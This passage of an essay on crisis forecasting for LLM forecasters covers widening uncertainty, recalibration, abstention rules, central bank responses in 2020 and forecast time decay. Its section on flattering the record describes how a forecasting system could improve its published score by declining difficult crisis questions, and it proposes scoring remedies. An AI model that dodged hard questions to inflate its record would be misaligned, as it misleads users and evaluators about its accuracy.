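GARCH and the adaptive rules all learn from past data what counts as a large error. Those data were little help in April 2020, when US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Payroll employment fell by about 15%, which Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, put at nearly 16 times the previous record fall. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, point out that if volatility has never more than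 tripled from one month to the next, a model fitted to that history will represent such a jump poorly.

They worked with vector autoregressions (VARs), popular economic models that predict several series, such as employment and prices, from the recent values of all of them. The pandemic created two problems for these models. Treating March to May 2020 as ordinary data distorted the estimated relationships so badly that the results were unusable. Leaving those months out gave sensible relationships, but the model then expected the following months to be as calm as 2019. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty". (In the published version, Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, say more cautiously that it "may" do so.)

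The economists kept the data from March to May but modelled shocks as temporarily larger. They estimated that shocks were about 17 times their normal size in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. They then assumed that the excess would shrink by 20% a month, which leaves shocks at about 16 times their normal size in June and 5 times in December. No data yet existed to check the 20%, so the width of their forecasts for the rest of the year depended on a judgement, which they intended to update as evidence arrived. They also knew when the crisis had started and could build that into the model, whereas an automatic rule has to detect a crisis from its own forecast errors.

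Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, came to prefer the simpler approach of dropping the data from March to June 2020 and otherwise continuing as before. From April 2020 to August 2021 they published monthly forecasts from a model they had built years earlier, fitted only to pre-pandemic data. Its forecasts were poor at first, but from July 2020 they were about as accurate as the median professional forecast. When they applied Lenza and Primiceri's method to forecasts for 2021, the central forecasts were similar but the ranges were much wider. They considered the range for GDP unreasonably wide and attributed this to uncertainty that faded too slowly in the model.

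A single recovery is weak evidence about whether a range was too wide. If a new wave had closed the economy again in 2021, the wide range might have looked wise. The narrower ranges also missed some outcomes. US unemployment fell faster than Schorfheide and Song's model predicted in July 2020 and fell outside the model's 90% range.

Common models of changing volatility treat every increase as permanent, so one extraordinary month can keep forecast ranges wide for years. Carriero and colleagues tested a model that also allows for brief spikes, in which the shocks to a series become 2 to 20 times as large for one month. After March 2020, its ranges were wider than before the pandemic but less extreme than the ordinary model's. Models with spikes also fitted the data better in the pandemic and in earlier turbulent periods, though the ordinary model did best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007.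 In a test on forecasts from 1975 to 2017, the version that Carriero and colleagues recommend was modestly more accurate than the ordinary one.

These economists mostly disagree about how long ranges should stay wide. An LLM forecaster faces the same problem when a minister resigns. The resignation might be an isolated scandal or the start of the government's collapse, and the system can't determine which from its own past errors.

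### Widening the answer to a yes-or-no question

Most questions for LLM forecasters ask for a probability. Conformal methods are not much use here, because the only possible "ranges" for a yes-or-no outcome are "yes", "no" and "either", and the last is another form of abstention. Widening a probability instead means moving it towards the base rate. If *b* is the base rate and *p* the original forecast, the new forecast is

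*b* + *k* × (*p* − *b*)

where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 1 the forecast stays the same, and with *k* = 0 it becomes the base rate. If prime ministers leave office in 4% of months, then *k* = 0.5 turns a forecast of 60% into 32% and a forecast of 1% into 2.5%. Moving every forecast towards 50% would be a mistake, since it would turn near-certainty that a prime minister is safe into a warning.

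Suppose a type of event happens half the time (a base rate of 50%). In a crisis, events to which the system assigns a 90% probability happen only 60% of the time. This table gives the expected Brier scores, which show when widening the stated uncertainty helps.

| Stated probability | If 60% of the events happen | If 90% of the events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
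| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a system gives 90% to events that happen only 60% of the time, cutting the forecast to 60% improves its expected Brier score by 0.09. If 90% was right, the same cut worsens the score by 0.09, so it helps on average only if the system is overconfident in more than half the cases where the cut is applied. Cutting to 50% is riskier because it improves the score by 0.08 if the system is overconfident and worsens it by 0.16 if 90% was right. The system would have to be overconfident in more than two-thirds of cases for that cut to help.

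The penalty is also symmetric for ranges scored with the CRPS. Keeping the old range when errors have tripled worsens the score exactly as much as tripling the range when errors have not changed. An operator who has only those two options should therefore widen the range only if a real change is more likely than not.

But the operator can usually widen a forecast partway. If there is a one-in-four chance that a 90% forecast should be 60%, the best forecast is the weighted average, 82.5%. Any real chance of overconfidence therefore justifies some widening, but a large change needs strong evidence. This is a good reason to prefer gradual adjustments to a switch that sharply cuts every forecast once someone declares a crisis.

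Recalibration can provide the evidence. The operator takes past forecasts of about 90%, counts how often the events happened, and replaces 90% with the observed percentage. If forecasts are overconfident in crises, they would need the opposite of the correction for hedging that some developers already apply. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention research going back to the late 1990s on keeping probabilities calibrated however conditions change.

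Ordinary forecasts can mask overconfidence in crises, so the operator needs a separate record of crisis forecasts. Even a short record can reveal a large error. If a system gave each of ten events a 90% probability and only six happened, it is probably overconfident, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time. This assumes the events are independent. Ten questions about the same coup may all depend on whether one general changes sides, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single question.

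### Late feedback and misplaced forecasts

All of these corrections depend on outcomes, which may arrive too late. Share prices provide an outcome every trading day, but a question about whether the prime minister will leave within 30 days can take a month to resolve. If the crisis lasts three weeks, the system could give narrow ranges throughout and widen them only afterwards. Gibbs and Candès designed their original rule for outcomes that arrive before the next forecast, and they leave delayed feedback as an open problem.

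The first results to arrive can also mislead. A question about whether a prime minister will leave office within 30 days resolves immediately if the prime minister resigns on day five, but stays open until day 30 if the prime minister survives. An operator who looks at the resolved questions after a week will find only departures, even if the system's probabilities were perfect. Recalibrating on them would push later forecasts too high. Waiting until a whole batch of questions has reached its deadline is safer, but lengthens the delay.

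The operator could get around this by asking shorter-term questions alongside the main one, such as whether another minister will resign by tomorrow evening. The results would show within days whether the system was doing unusually badly. But a system could predict tomorrow's resignations well and still be wrong about how the revolt will end, so the operator would need evidence that errors on the two kinds of question are correlated.

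Widening the range also doesn't help much when the forecast is centred in the wrong place. In April 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model predicted that US unemployment would average 5.2% in the second quarter, but it averaged 13.1%. To include that figure, a symmetrical range around 5.2% would have had to stretch down to −2.7%, which is impossible. The model also predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8%, but it fell by 9.4%.

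A month later, its errors went the other way. Given the April data, the model predicted that unemployment would stay above 13% until the end of 2021, but it fell below 6%. When Schorfheide and Song also included the extreme new data in fitting the model, the range for GDP became much wider, but the central forecast moved further from the truth. At its lowest point, the central forecast put GDP more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level, compared with about 20% when they left the new data out of the fitting.

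A rule can correct a misplaced forecast if the errors stay in the same direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted the upper and lower ends of their COVID-19 ranges separately, so a run of forecasts that were too low could raise the upper end without also moving the lower end down. That worked in California because the ensemble had been underpredicting deaths for weeks, in many states at once. In April 2020, there was no such run of errors to use in correcting Schorfheide and Song's model, and by May a correction based on April's error would have made its unemployment forecast even worse.

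## The case for declining to answer

In April 2020, forecasters had no series of past errors they could use to learn how much to widen a forecast or in which direction to shift it. One option in such a situation is to give no number.

The argument for declining to answer is mostly about trust. People listen to an LLM forecaster because of its record, and nearly all of that record comes from ordinary questions. If the system gives a 60% chance that a prime minister will fall during a party revolt, readers will probably trust that number as much as its forecast of next month's inflation, even though it has almost no record on revolts. A more cautious number, such as 50%, doesn't solve this, because readers can't distinguish it from a well-founded forecast of a close vote, whereas they wouldn't mistake a refusal for a forecast.

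But a refusal also takes away whatever the forecast was worth, so the operator needs a rule for when that loss is acceptable.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an input. Suppose a machine reads handwritten postcodes, each misread postcode costs $1, and a clerk can read one correctly for 10 cents. The machine should pass a postcode to the clerk whenever the chance of misreading it is above 10%.

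The same reasoning works for probabilities. A calibrated forecaster who states the probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). If abstaining costs *c* on the same scale, the forecaster should abstain whenever

*p*(1 − *p*) > *c*

With *c* = 0.21, the forecaster abstains when its probability is between 30% and 70%, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With *c* = 0.09, it answers only when its probability is at most 10% or at least 90%. If *c* is 0.25 or more, it always answers.

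This is the wrong test for a crisis. Suppose a prime minister faces a confidence vote that really is a toss-up, and the system correctly gives a 50% chance of departure, compared with a base rate of 4%. The system also gives a 5% chance that a port will close, compared with a base rate of 10%, but the real chance is 30% because unrest has spread unnoticed.

| | Confidence vote | Port closure |
|---|---|---|
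| Stated probability | 50% | 5% |
| Real probability | 50% | 30% |
| Brier score the stated probability implies | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Decision under Chow's rule (*c* = 0.21) | Abstain | Answer |
| Real expected score of the forecast | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Real expected score of the base rate | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Chow's rule keeps the confident but wrong forecast, which is slightly less accurate than the base rate, and discards the 50–50 forecast, which would have been far more accurate.

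*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that if a system hands the cases it declines to someone else, we should judge the two by their combined results. A fixed penalty for declining to answer is appropriate only if whoever takes over does equally well on every case. That is roughly true of a clerk reading postcodes, but not of someone who has to guess whether a government will fall.

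Suppose the user falls back on the base rate *b*, and the real probability is *q*. The two expected scores are then

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² with the forecast, and *q*(1 − *q*) + (*b* − *q*)² without it.

The first term, the uncertainty of the event, is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The system should abstain only if its own expected error, (*p* − *q*)², is larger than that of whatever the user would rely on instead. A calibrated forecaster never has a reason to abstain on these grounds, however close the vote, so the decision to abstain should depend on doubt about the system's calibration.

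Supporters of widening have a good reply. An operator who can estimate both errors can also move the forecast part of the way to the base rate, and the best mixture will score at least as well as either number alone. Refusal therefore needs a further justification. One is that the user may have a better fallback than the system has. The port manager, for example, knows that the dockworkers walked out this morning. Another justification is that the errors may be impossible to estimate. The 46% forecast for the prime minister assumed a one-in-four chance that the analysis was worthless, and in a new kind of crisis that probability could be a guess. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can quantify from those they can't.

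### Measuring how well a system abstains

Ran El-Yaniv helped develop selective prediction, the modern version of Chow's idea, with Yair Wiener in 2010 and Yonatan Geifman in 2017. It describes a system by two numbers, the share of questions it answers (the answer rate) and its average error on those answers (the risk). Raising the confidence needed for an answer lowers the answer rate and usually the risk. Plotting risk against answer rate for every confidence threshold gives a curve. If the system is usually less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, risk falls quickly as it answers fewer questions.

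A single score can hide the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving right ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining. A fair test has to compare them at the same answer rate, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident answers.

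Zhang and colleagues used such a test in October 2026 to compare two ways of making language models abstain on factual questions. One trains the model to abstain, for example by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The other leaves the model unchanged and withholds any answer whose confidence, measured by a separate method, is below a threshold.

The models trained to abstain chose which answers to withhold about as well as a threshold based on a strong confidence measure, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. About 85% of the answers withheld by that threshold would have been wrong, compared with 84% for the models trained to abstain and 59% for a threshold based on the model's own word probabilities. The remaining advantage of training came from better answers, so Zhang and colleagues trained models only for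 accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. With their most consistent confidence measure, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the strongest model trained to abstain, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

In a crisis, an abstention threshold may be more useful than trained abstention because an operator can change it in an afternoon. Trained abstention was hard to adjust. Changing the reward for a refusal and retraining moved the answer rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

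These were relatively small models answering questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to forecasts, or even to other factual questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a learned selector answered more questions from one trivia collection than a calibrated confidence filter did, and with a lower error rate. The researchers do not treat this as evidence that abstention is reliable across datasets, which is closer to what a crisis would require.

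A model that decides for itself when to abstain may have the same problem as Chow's rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could decline any of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers estimated the confidence level at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline. If confidence drives the decision, as the title states, the model will still answer when it is confidently wrong.

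### An early forecaster that chose its questions

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Danny Halawi and colleagues, tested selective answering on forecasts. Their system combined news searches with versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Across all questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting platforms.

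Halawi and colleagues found on earlier questions that the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, early in the period a question was open, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. They then let it answer a new set of questions only under those conditions.

| When the system answers | Share of forecasts | System's score | Crowd's score |
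|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd is between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three of five dates | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

Under the first condition, the system answered the uncertain questions and skipped those on which the crowd was confident, which is close to the reverse of Chow's rule. Its average score got much worse, but it went from trailing the crowd to roughly matching it. If the crowd's forecast is available for the skipped questions, this is the sensible choice.

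But the gains were small. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system had beaten it by 0.047 on the earlier questions but beat it by only 0.002 on the new ones. Using the system's forecasts in that range and the crowd's everywhere else would have scored about 0.148, barely better than the crowd alone. Averaging the two forecasts on every question, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, did better, at 0.146. So even when there was another forecast to defer to, averaging worked better than choosing between the two.

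### Answering for tomorrow but not for next month

A system can answer part of a question and decline the rest. During a cabinet revolt, it may be able to forecast tomorrow's exchange rate reasonably well but next month's hardly at all. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, worked out how a system should decide how far ahead to forecast.

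The operator first chooses a minimum answer rate, say 80% of all the days to be forecast. The aim is then to make the average error on the answered days as small as possible. This is bounded abstention, and the minimum stops the system from reaching a perfect score by never answering. If *r*(*t*) is the expected error on day *t*, the best policy is to answer up to the day *e* that minimises

*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*e*) − *g* × *e*

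Here *g* is a reward for each day answered. The operator tries different values of *g* on a separate set of series until the average answer rate is 80%.

Suppose *g*, the reward for each day the system answers, is 5, and the expected errors for the next five days are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. The system answers through day 3, when the expected error of 4 is still below the reward, and stops before day 4, when the expected error rises to 7.

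The near future is sometimes harder to predict than the hours that follow. Traffic is difficult to predict just after a crash, but it should be back to normal a few hours later. Suppose the expected errors for the next five hours are 9, 7, 2, 3 and 8, and each hour forecast earns a reward of 5. A system that has to start with the first hour would decline altogether, because even its best option, forecasting the first four hours, would bring a total error of 21 for a reward of 20. Stradiotti and colleagues also derive a policy that can start later, which would forecast only hours 3 and 4.

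These policies were tested on 24 public datasets, with minimum answer rates from 70% to 95%. Even the simplest policy, which answers for the whole period or not at all, beat the rival methods on 22 of them. The error on the forecasts it gave was on average 14% lower than that of the two best rivals. Letting the system stop early reduced the error by another 7%, and letting it also start late reduced it by a further 2%. The last gain was small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so there was rarely a reason to skip the first steps.

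This is good evidence for stopping early in ordinary conditions. But the method estimates its likely errors from past series and assumes that the series are exchangeable, as standard conformal prediction assumes for errors. Stradiotti and colleagues say that it handles ambiguity, where the outcome is hard to predict from the inputs, and leave novelty for future work. A coup in a country with no recent coups is a problem of novelty, so the method could underestimate its errors there and forecast the whole month instead of stopping early.

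An abstention threshold can also block too many forecasts. In *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) set thresholds on one part of each dataset so that at least half of the forecasts would pass. When conditions differed in the part used for testing, some of these thresholds let no forecasts through. In a crisis, an operator may be unable to keep both the threshold and the answer rate that were set in advance.

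### What two central banks published instead

The best-documented refusals by professional forecasters come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve's policymakers normally publish projections for the US economy every three months, and a set was due at their March 2020 meeting. Two days before it, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *Fed's economic forecasts to give window into extent of coronavirus fears*, quoted the economist Roberto Perli, who doubted that the policymakers could produce useful projections: "What kind of assumptions will condition the forecast?"

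Federal Reserve policymakers submitted no economic projections for their meeting on March 15, 2020. In the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, the chair, Jerome Powell, told colleagues "We just don't know" how the situation would develop, and another participant spoke of "Knightian uncertainty". At the press conference that evening, excerpted in EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell's March 15, 2020 Press Conference* (2020), Powell said he expected a weak second quarter but called the spread of the virus "unknowable".

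The policymakers still had forecasts to work with. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) for that meeting, the staff predicted falling output and rising unemployment in the first half of the year. The staff also presented two scenarios. In one, the economy started to recover in the second half of 2020, and in the other it fell into recession and did not recover properly until 2021. The policymakers cut interest rates by a full percentage point the same day. The participant who had mentioned Knightian uncertainty argued for planning for the worst rather than weighting the possible outcomes equally. Policymakers can decide this way without stating probabilities, but they still have to decide how much to spend on avoiding the worst case.

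The public had only the old projections, from December. Calculated Risk's *FOMC Projections and Press Conference* (2020) compares them with the next set, from June. In December most policymakers expected the economy to grow by 2.0% to 2.2% in 2020, but by June they expected it to shrink by 5.5% to 7.6%. Someone who looked up the Fed's latest projection in April would have found a forecast of steady growth. An LLM forecaster could mislead people in the same way. If last week it gave the prime minister an 8% chance of leaving, and today it declines to answer, it should also withdraw the earlier forecast.

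The Bank of England's economic reports usually include fan charts, which show how likely it thinks different paths for the economy are. In May 2020 the Bank replaced these projections with "a simple illustrative scenario" (Bank of England, 2020). According to Schroders' *BoE holds steady but further easing looks likely*, this was the first such report without fan charts since the 1990s. The scenario showed what would happen under simplified assumptions about the pandemic and people's responses to it. The Bank called it "highly conditional" and added estimates of how much the results would change if important variables were different.

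A scenario can be useful because readers can see its assumptions and replace those they disagree with. But it gives no probability, so nobody can grade it afterwards, and readers may still mistake it for a forecast. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of sharpest recession on record* presented the Bank's scenario as a warning in the headline, while the BBC's economics editor explained further down that the Bank was not confident enough to call it a forecast.

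Choosing a single scenario can also introduce a bias that a probability forecast would have exposed. In the Bank's scenario, output fell by 3% in the first quarter and a further 25% in the second, then recovered rapidly. Davies (2020), in *Bank of England's V-shaped scenario differs from the Fed's view*, argued that this was probably the least bad path still feasible, and that an unbiased central projection would have been much worse. An economist quoted by the BBC also called the scenario optimistic, particularly its assumption that unemployment would return to its earlier low within two years.

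Two contrasting scenarios, like those of the Fed's staff, are harder to mistake for a forecast. An LLM forecaster could also give the probability of an outcome under each scenario. It might give the prime minister a 75% chance of leaving if the finance minister resigns this week and a 15% chance otherwise, while declining to say how likely the resignation is. Once the week is over, people can grade the forecast whose condition came true.

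### Passing on a market price

A system can also decline to make its own forecast and defer to a prediction market. If traders are paying 45 cents for a contract that pays $1 when the prime minister leaves office within 30 days, the system can report a market probability of 45%. This gives the user a number without implying that the system's own track record supports it.

By the earlier argument, the system should defer to the market when it expects the market's error to be smaller. Markets have an advantage in a crisis because traders can react within seconds and may know things that haven't reached the news. For example, according to the Fed's minutes, futures prices just before the March 2020 meeting implied a rate cut of one percentage point, which is what policymakers then decided.

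The same minutes show why deferring is risky. Trading in US government bonds, normally among the easiest assets in the world to buy and sell, was "severely impaired". Some dealers would not quote prices, and the usual link between bond and futures prices had broken. According to the transcript, hedge funds were selling to meet demands for cash, and foreign reserve managers were selling to raise it. Bond prices that week partly reflected who needed money, so they were a less reliable guide to what investors expected. Before passing on a price, a system should check that trading volume is still reasonable and that the gap between buying and selling prices is not unusually large.

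Prediction markets on political crises are often small, which makes them easier to distort, and most questions about a particular port or ministry have no market at all. Deferring to market prices can also become circular. If many traders rely on LLM forecasters that report the market price, the price contains less independent information than it seems to.

Users also need to know where a forecast came from. The model that Good Judgment criticised for closely tracking market prices was in effect already deferring to the market, but its output looked like an independent forecast. Anyone who compared it with market prices would have wrongly concluded that two independent sources agreed. The Bank of England at least disclosed that its scenario relied on market prices, including the interest rate path that traders expected.

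### Flattering the record

The main objection to letting a forecasting system abstain is that it can improve its record by avoiding difficult questions. Suppose a system answers 80 ordinary questions with an average Brier score of 0.10 and 20 crisis questions with an average of 0.30. Its overall score is 0.14. If it declines the crisis questions, its published score improves to 0.10, although its forecasts are no better.

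One remedy is to score every refusal as if the system had stated the base rate. If the base rate scores 0.35 on the 20 crisis questions, declining them worsens the overall score from 0.14 to 0.15, so the system should have answered. If the base rate scores 0.25, declining improves the overall score to 0.13, which is fair because the user was better off without the forecasts. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, declining improves the expected score only when there is reason to doubt the system's calibration.

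Someone other than the forecaster has to set the base rates in advance, and in a crisis that choice can greatly change the penalty for refusing to answer. If the base rate for a prime minister's departure is 4%, calculated over all months, a refusal scores 0.92 when the prime minister leaves. If it is 40%, because the organisers count only months with mass resignations, the same refusal scores 0.36. A system that faces the 0.92 penalty during a revolt will have a strong incentive to answer, even when its forecast is little more than a guess.

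The alternative is to fix the answer rate beforehand and compare systems only at that rate, as Zhang and colleagues did. An annual average is not enough, because a system could decline all 50 crisis questions in a year of 1,000 questions and still report an answer rate of 95%. The organisers would have to set a separate rate for questions with high news flux, and define high news flux before the outcomes were known. They should also use one set of questions to choose the conditions for answering and another to test them, as Halawi and colleagues did. If Halawi and colleagues had reported only the first set, their system would have appeared to beat an uncertain crowd easily.

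## The case for forecasts that expire

In a fast-moving crisis, often the only problem with a forecast is that it is out of date. People who favour expiry therefore want the system to keep forecasting rather than abstain, but to put an end time on each forecast and replace it quickly.

Expiring forecasts suit LLM forecasters better than people. Scott Alexander's question about colds cost $8 to forecast. At that price, a new forecast every three hours would cost $64 a day, while a human team would need weeks to produce one. Newer forecasts are also much more accurate. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI agents with news search, reports that the agents got 62–65% of questions right early in the period before the outcome and 77–80% a day before it. Many questions had probably become easier by then, but someone still relying on the early forecast would not benefit from that.

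Forecasters use "time decay" for any of three adjustments: lowering a probability as its deadline approaches, giving old forecasts and errors less weight, or moving an ageing forecast towards the base rate. The third is usually a mistake.

### When the deadline gets closer

Suppose an LLM forecaster gives the prime minister a 40% chance of leaving within 30 days. Twenty days later the prime minister is still in office, and the website still shows 40%. That is probably too high, because only ten days remain.

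The simplest correction assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a prime minister who is still in office faces the same risk every day. If the hazard is *h* per day, the probability of leaving before the deadline is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*h* × days left)

A forecast of 40% with 30 days left implies a daily hazard *h* of about 0.017. With 10 days left, the same hazard gives a probability of about 16%. Software can make this correction every day without reading any news.

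*Decay Functions*, a blog post about such corrections, uses a simpler rule for a constant hazard, lowering the probability in a straight line over time. With a third of the time left, 40% becomes 13%, which is close enough. But the rule fails for high probabilities. A forecast of 90% should fall to 54% after 20 of the 30 days, but the rule gives 30%.

Risk is rarely constant during a crisis. Most of it may come from a confidence vote on a known date, or it may be highest at the start and fade as a revolt loses momentum. The table shows how a 40% forecast should change in each case if the prime minister survives and there is no other news.

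| Days since the forecast | Same risk every day | All the risk in a vote on day 25 | Risk halves every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 29% | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 16% | 40% | 2% |
| 26 | 7% | 0% | Under 1% |

On day 20, a system that assumed a constant hazard would estimate far too low a risk from the vote and too high a risk from the fading revolt. The risk from an ultimatum, like the risk from the vote, stays low until the deadline. If the danger comes from mass rallies every Saturday, the probability should fall in steps, one after each peaceful weekend.

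The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the hazard. Suppose the 40% was an average of two equally likely possibilities, a serious revolt with a 76% chance of bringing down the prime minister within 30 days and a minor one with a 4% chance. If the prime minister survives 20 days, the minor revolt becomes more likely, so the forecast should fall to about 12% instead of 16%.

None of this applies to a question about a fixed date, such as whether the currency will be below a certain level on the 30th. As that date approaches, the forecast should become more certain, but nobody can say in advance which way it will move.

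### Giving old forecasts less weight

When an operator combines several forecasts of the same event, the older ones may reflect a situation that no longer exists. A common remedy is to give each forecast a weight that halves at fixed intervals. With a half-life of two days, a six-day-old forecast has an eighth the weight of a new one. If the old forecast was 20% and the new one is 60%, the weighted average is 56%, while a plain average is 40%.

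Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, explain when it makes sense for forecasts to expire. Suppose that between each forecast and the next there is a 10% chance of an event that makes all earlier forecasts obsolete. A forecast followed by *n* others is then still valid with probability 0.9ⁿ, which halves about every seven forecasts. They measure a forecast's age by the number of later forecasts instead of days, because people forecast more often when there is news, so forecasts expire faster in a crisis.

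The evidence for fixed decay is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some by trading in a prediction market and others by stating probabilities. Market prices beat the simple average of the stated probabilities, but the teams that stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers applied time decay, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. Because this comparison combines all three adjustments, it doesn't show how much the decay contributed.

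In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used three seasons of Tetlock's tournaments to choose how many old forecasts to discard in the fourth. They kept only the latest 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams, but 53% or 73% from superforecasters, depending on how they combined the forecasts. The difference may partly reflect crowd size, since there were 430 ordinary forecasters and only 139 superforecasters. Individual errors cancel out less when fewer forecasts remain, and *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) treats recency and crowd size as competing concerns.

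Hassoun and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, each with an average of 893 forecasts. The plain median of all forecasts had a Brier score of 0.143. Keeping only the latest 20% did no better, and weighting by exponential decay did worse, at 0.151. Their own method, which scored 0.137, starts from exponential decay and then checks at each point whether the forecasts before and after it look different. Each forecast's weight is the estimated probability that it came after the latest real change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, opinion shifted during a burst of forecasting in early August 2017. The method assigned weights below 0.25 to forecasts made before the shift and weights of 0.8 or more to later ones.

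It seems more useful to ask whether anything has changed than how many days have passed. But the method can only follow the crowd, and it gave several wrong answers because the crowd was wrong.

A crowd has to keep some old forecasts because it can't produce hundreds of new ones on demand. An LLM forecaster can often avoid this problem by running five times this afternoon and dropping yesterday's results. Rerunning doesn't remove errors that all five runs share.

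### Giving old errors less weight

An operator can't rerun the past in the same way to get a new record of errors. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from past errors, normally counts an error from three years ago as much as last week's. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give old errors less weight. (Adaptive conformal inference instead changes the level of the range after each hit or miss.)

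In the main example, the error from *i* forecasts ago has weight ρⁱ, where ρ is slightly below 1. The next error, still unknown, has weight 1, and the method cautiously treats it as infinitely large. For a 90% range, the method adds up the weights starting from the smallest error, and the margin is the past error at which the sum reaches at least 90% of the total weight.

Suppose the operator has 999 weekly errors and a crisis makes every new error larger than all the old ones. Without weights, the margin reaches the size of the new errors only after 111 weeks. With ρ = 0.99 it takes ten weeks, and with ρ = 0.95 it takes two.

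Giving older errors less weight shrinks the effective record. With ρ = 0.95, the range depends on the equivalent of about 40 equally weighted errors, so it varies even when conditions are stable. A 90% range becomes unlimited if ρ is below 0.9, a half-life of about six and a half forecasts, because the unknown next error alone then has more than 10% of the weight.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with ρ = 0.99. Ordinary 90% ranges contained 85% of the outcomes, while the weighted ranges contained 89% and were 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the forecasting model, coverage stayed at 89% and the ranges became 7% narrower than the ordinary ones, because the forecasts had improved. They then shuffled the data to remove any change over time. The weights no longer helped, but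 they widened the ranges by only 2% to 4% on average.

That is a small drawback for protection against gradual change. Sudden change is harder to protect against. If conditions changed abruptly *k* forecasts ago and have been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is still 90 percentage points after ten forecasts, so a 90% range has no guaranteed coverage. The bound falls below 10 points only after 230 forecasts. Actual coverage may be much better, but an operator can't count on that in the first week of a coup.

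A forecasting system's past errors may also come from a model it no longer uses. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared ways of predicting language models' scores on a coding benchmark. Predicting from the most recent result gave 45% less error than averaging all earlier results. An operator who has just replaced the model inside a forecasting system has a similar reason to discount the system's old record, although coding scores are not event forecasts.

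### Should an old forecast fade towards the base rate?

A forecast can be out of date without being overconfident. It is therefore a mistake to assume that an unrevised forecast gets worse every day and to move it a little closer to the base rate each morning.

Suppose on Monday a calibrated system gives the government a 60% chance of losing a confidence vote on Thursday. Governments lose 10% of such votes. By Wednesday, undecided legislators have started to say how they will vote, and the chance of defeat is now either 90% or 30%. Based on Monday's information, the two were equally likely, so someone who has heard nothing since then should still say 60%, the average. Monday's forecast is still calibrated, because 60% of the events the system gives a 60% chance happen, no matter when anyone reads the forecasts.

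| Forecast used on Wednesday | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Monday's 60% | 0.24 |
| Monday's forecast moved halfway to the base rate, 35% | 0.30 |
| A new forecast, either 90% or 30% | 0.15 |

Fading makes the old forecast worse. The 0.09 gap between the old and new forecasts is lost sharpness, which only new information can recover.

Readers usually have learned something, though, even if it's only that the news has become busier. Suppose a system gives 1,000 prime ministers a 1% chance of leaving office within 30 days, and ten leave. In 50 of these cases, reports surge soon after the forecast, and about five of those 50 prime ministers leave. The original forecasts were calibrated, but after a surge the right probability is about 10%. Fading the forecast towards a base rate of 4% would raise it, but not nearly enough. If the original forecast had been 60%, the right probability after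 a similar surge might be 75%, but fading would lower the forecast.

Fading a forecast toward the base rate can be right when the forecast is applied to a later period than the one it was made for. During a revolt in March, a system may give the prime minister a 60% chance of leaving "in the next 30 days". Someone who applies that number in June is asking about a different 30 days. The March revolt is weak evidence about June, so a forecast for June should be closer to the base rate.

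A system's old forecasts may also have been overconfident from the start. If so, the operator should correct new forecasts on the day the system issues them, as supporters of widening propose, instead of waiting for them to age.

### New forecasts from old models

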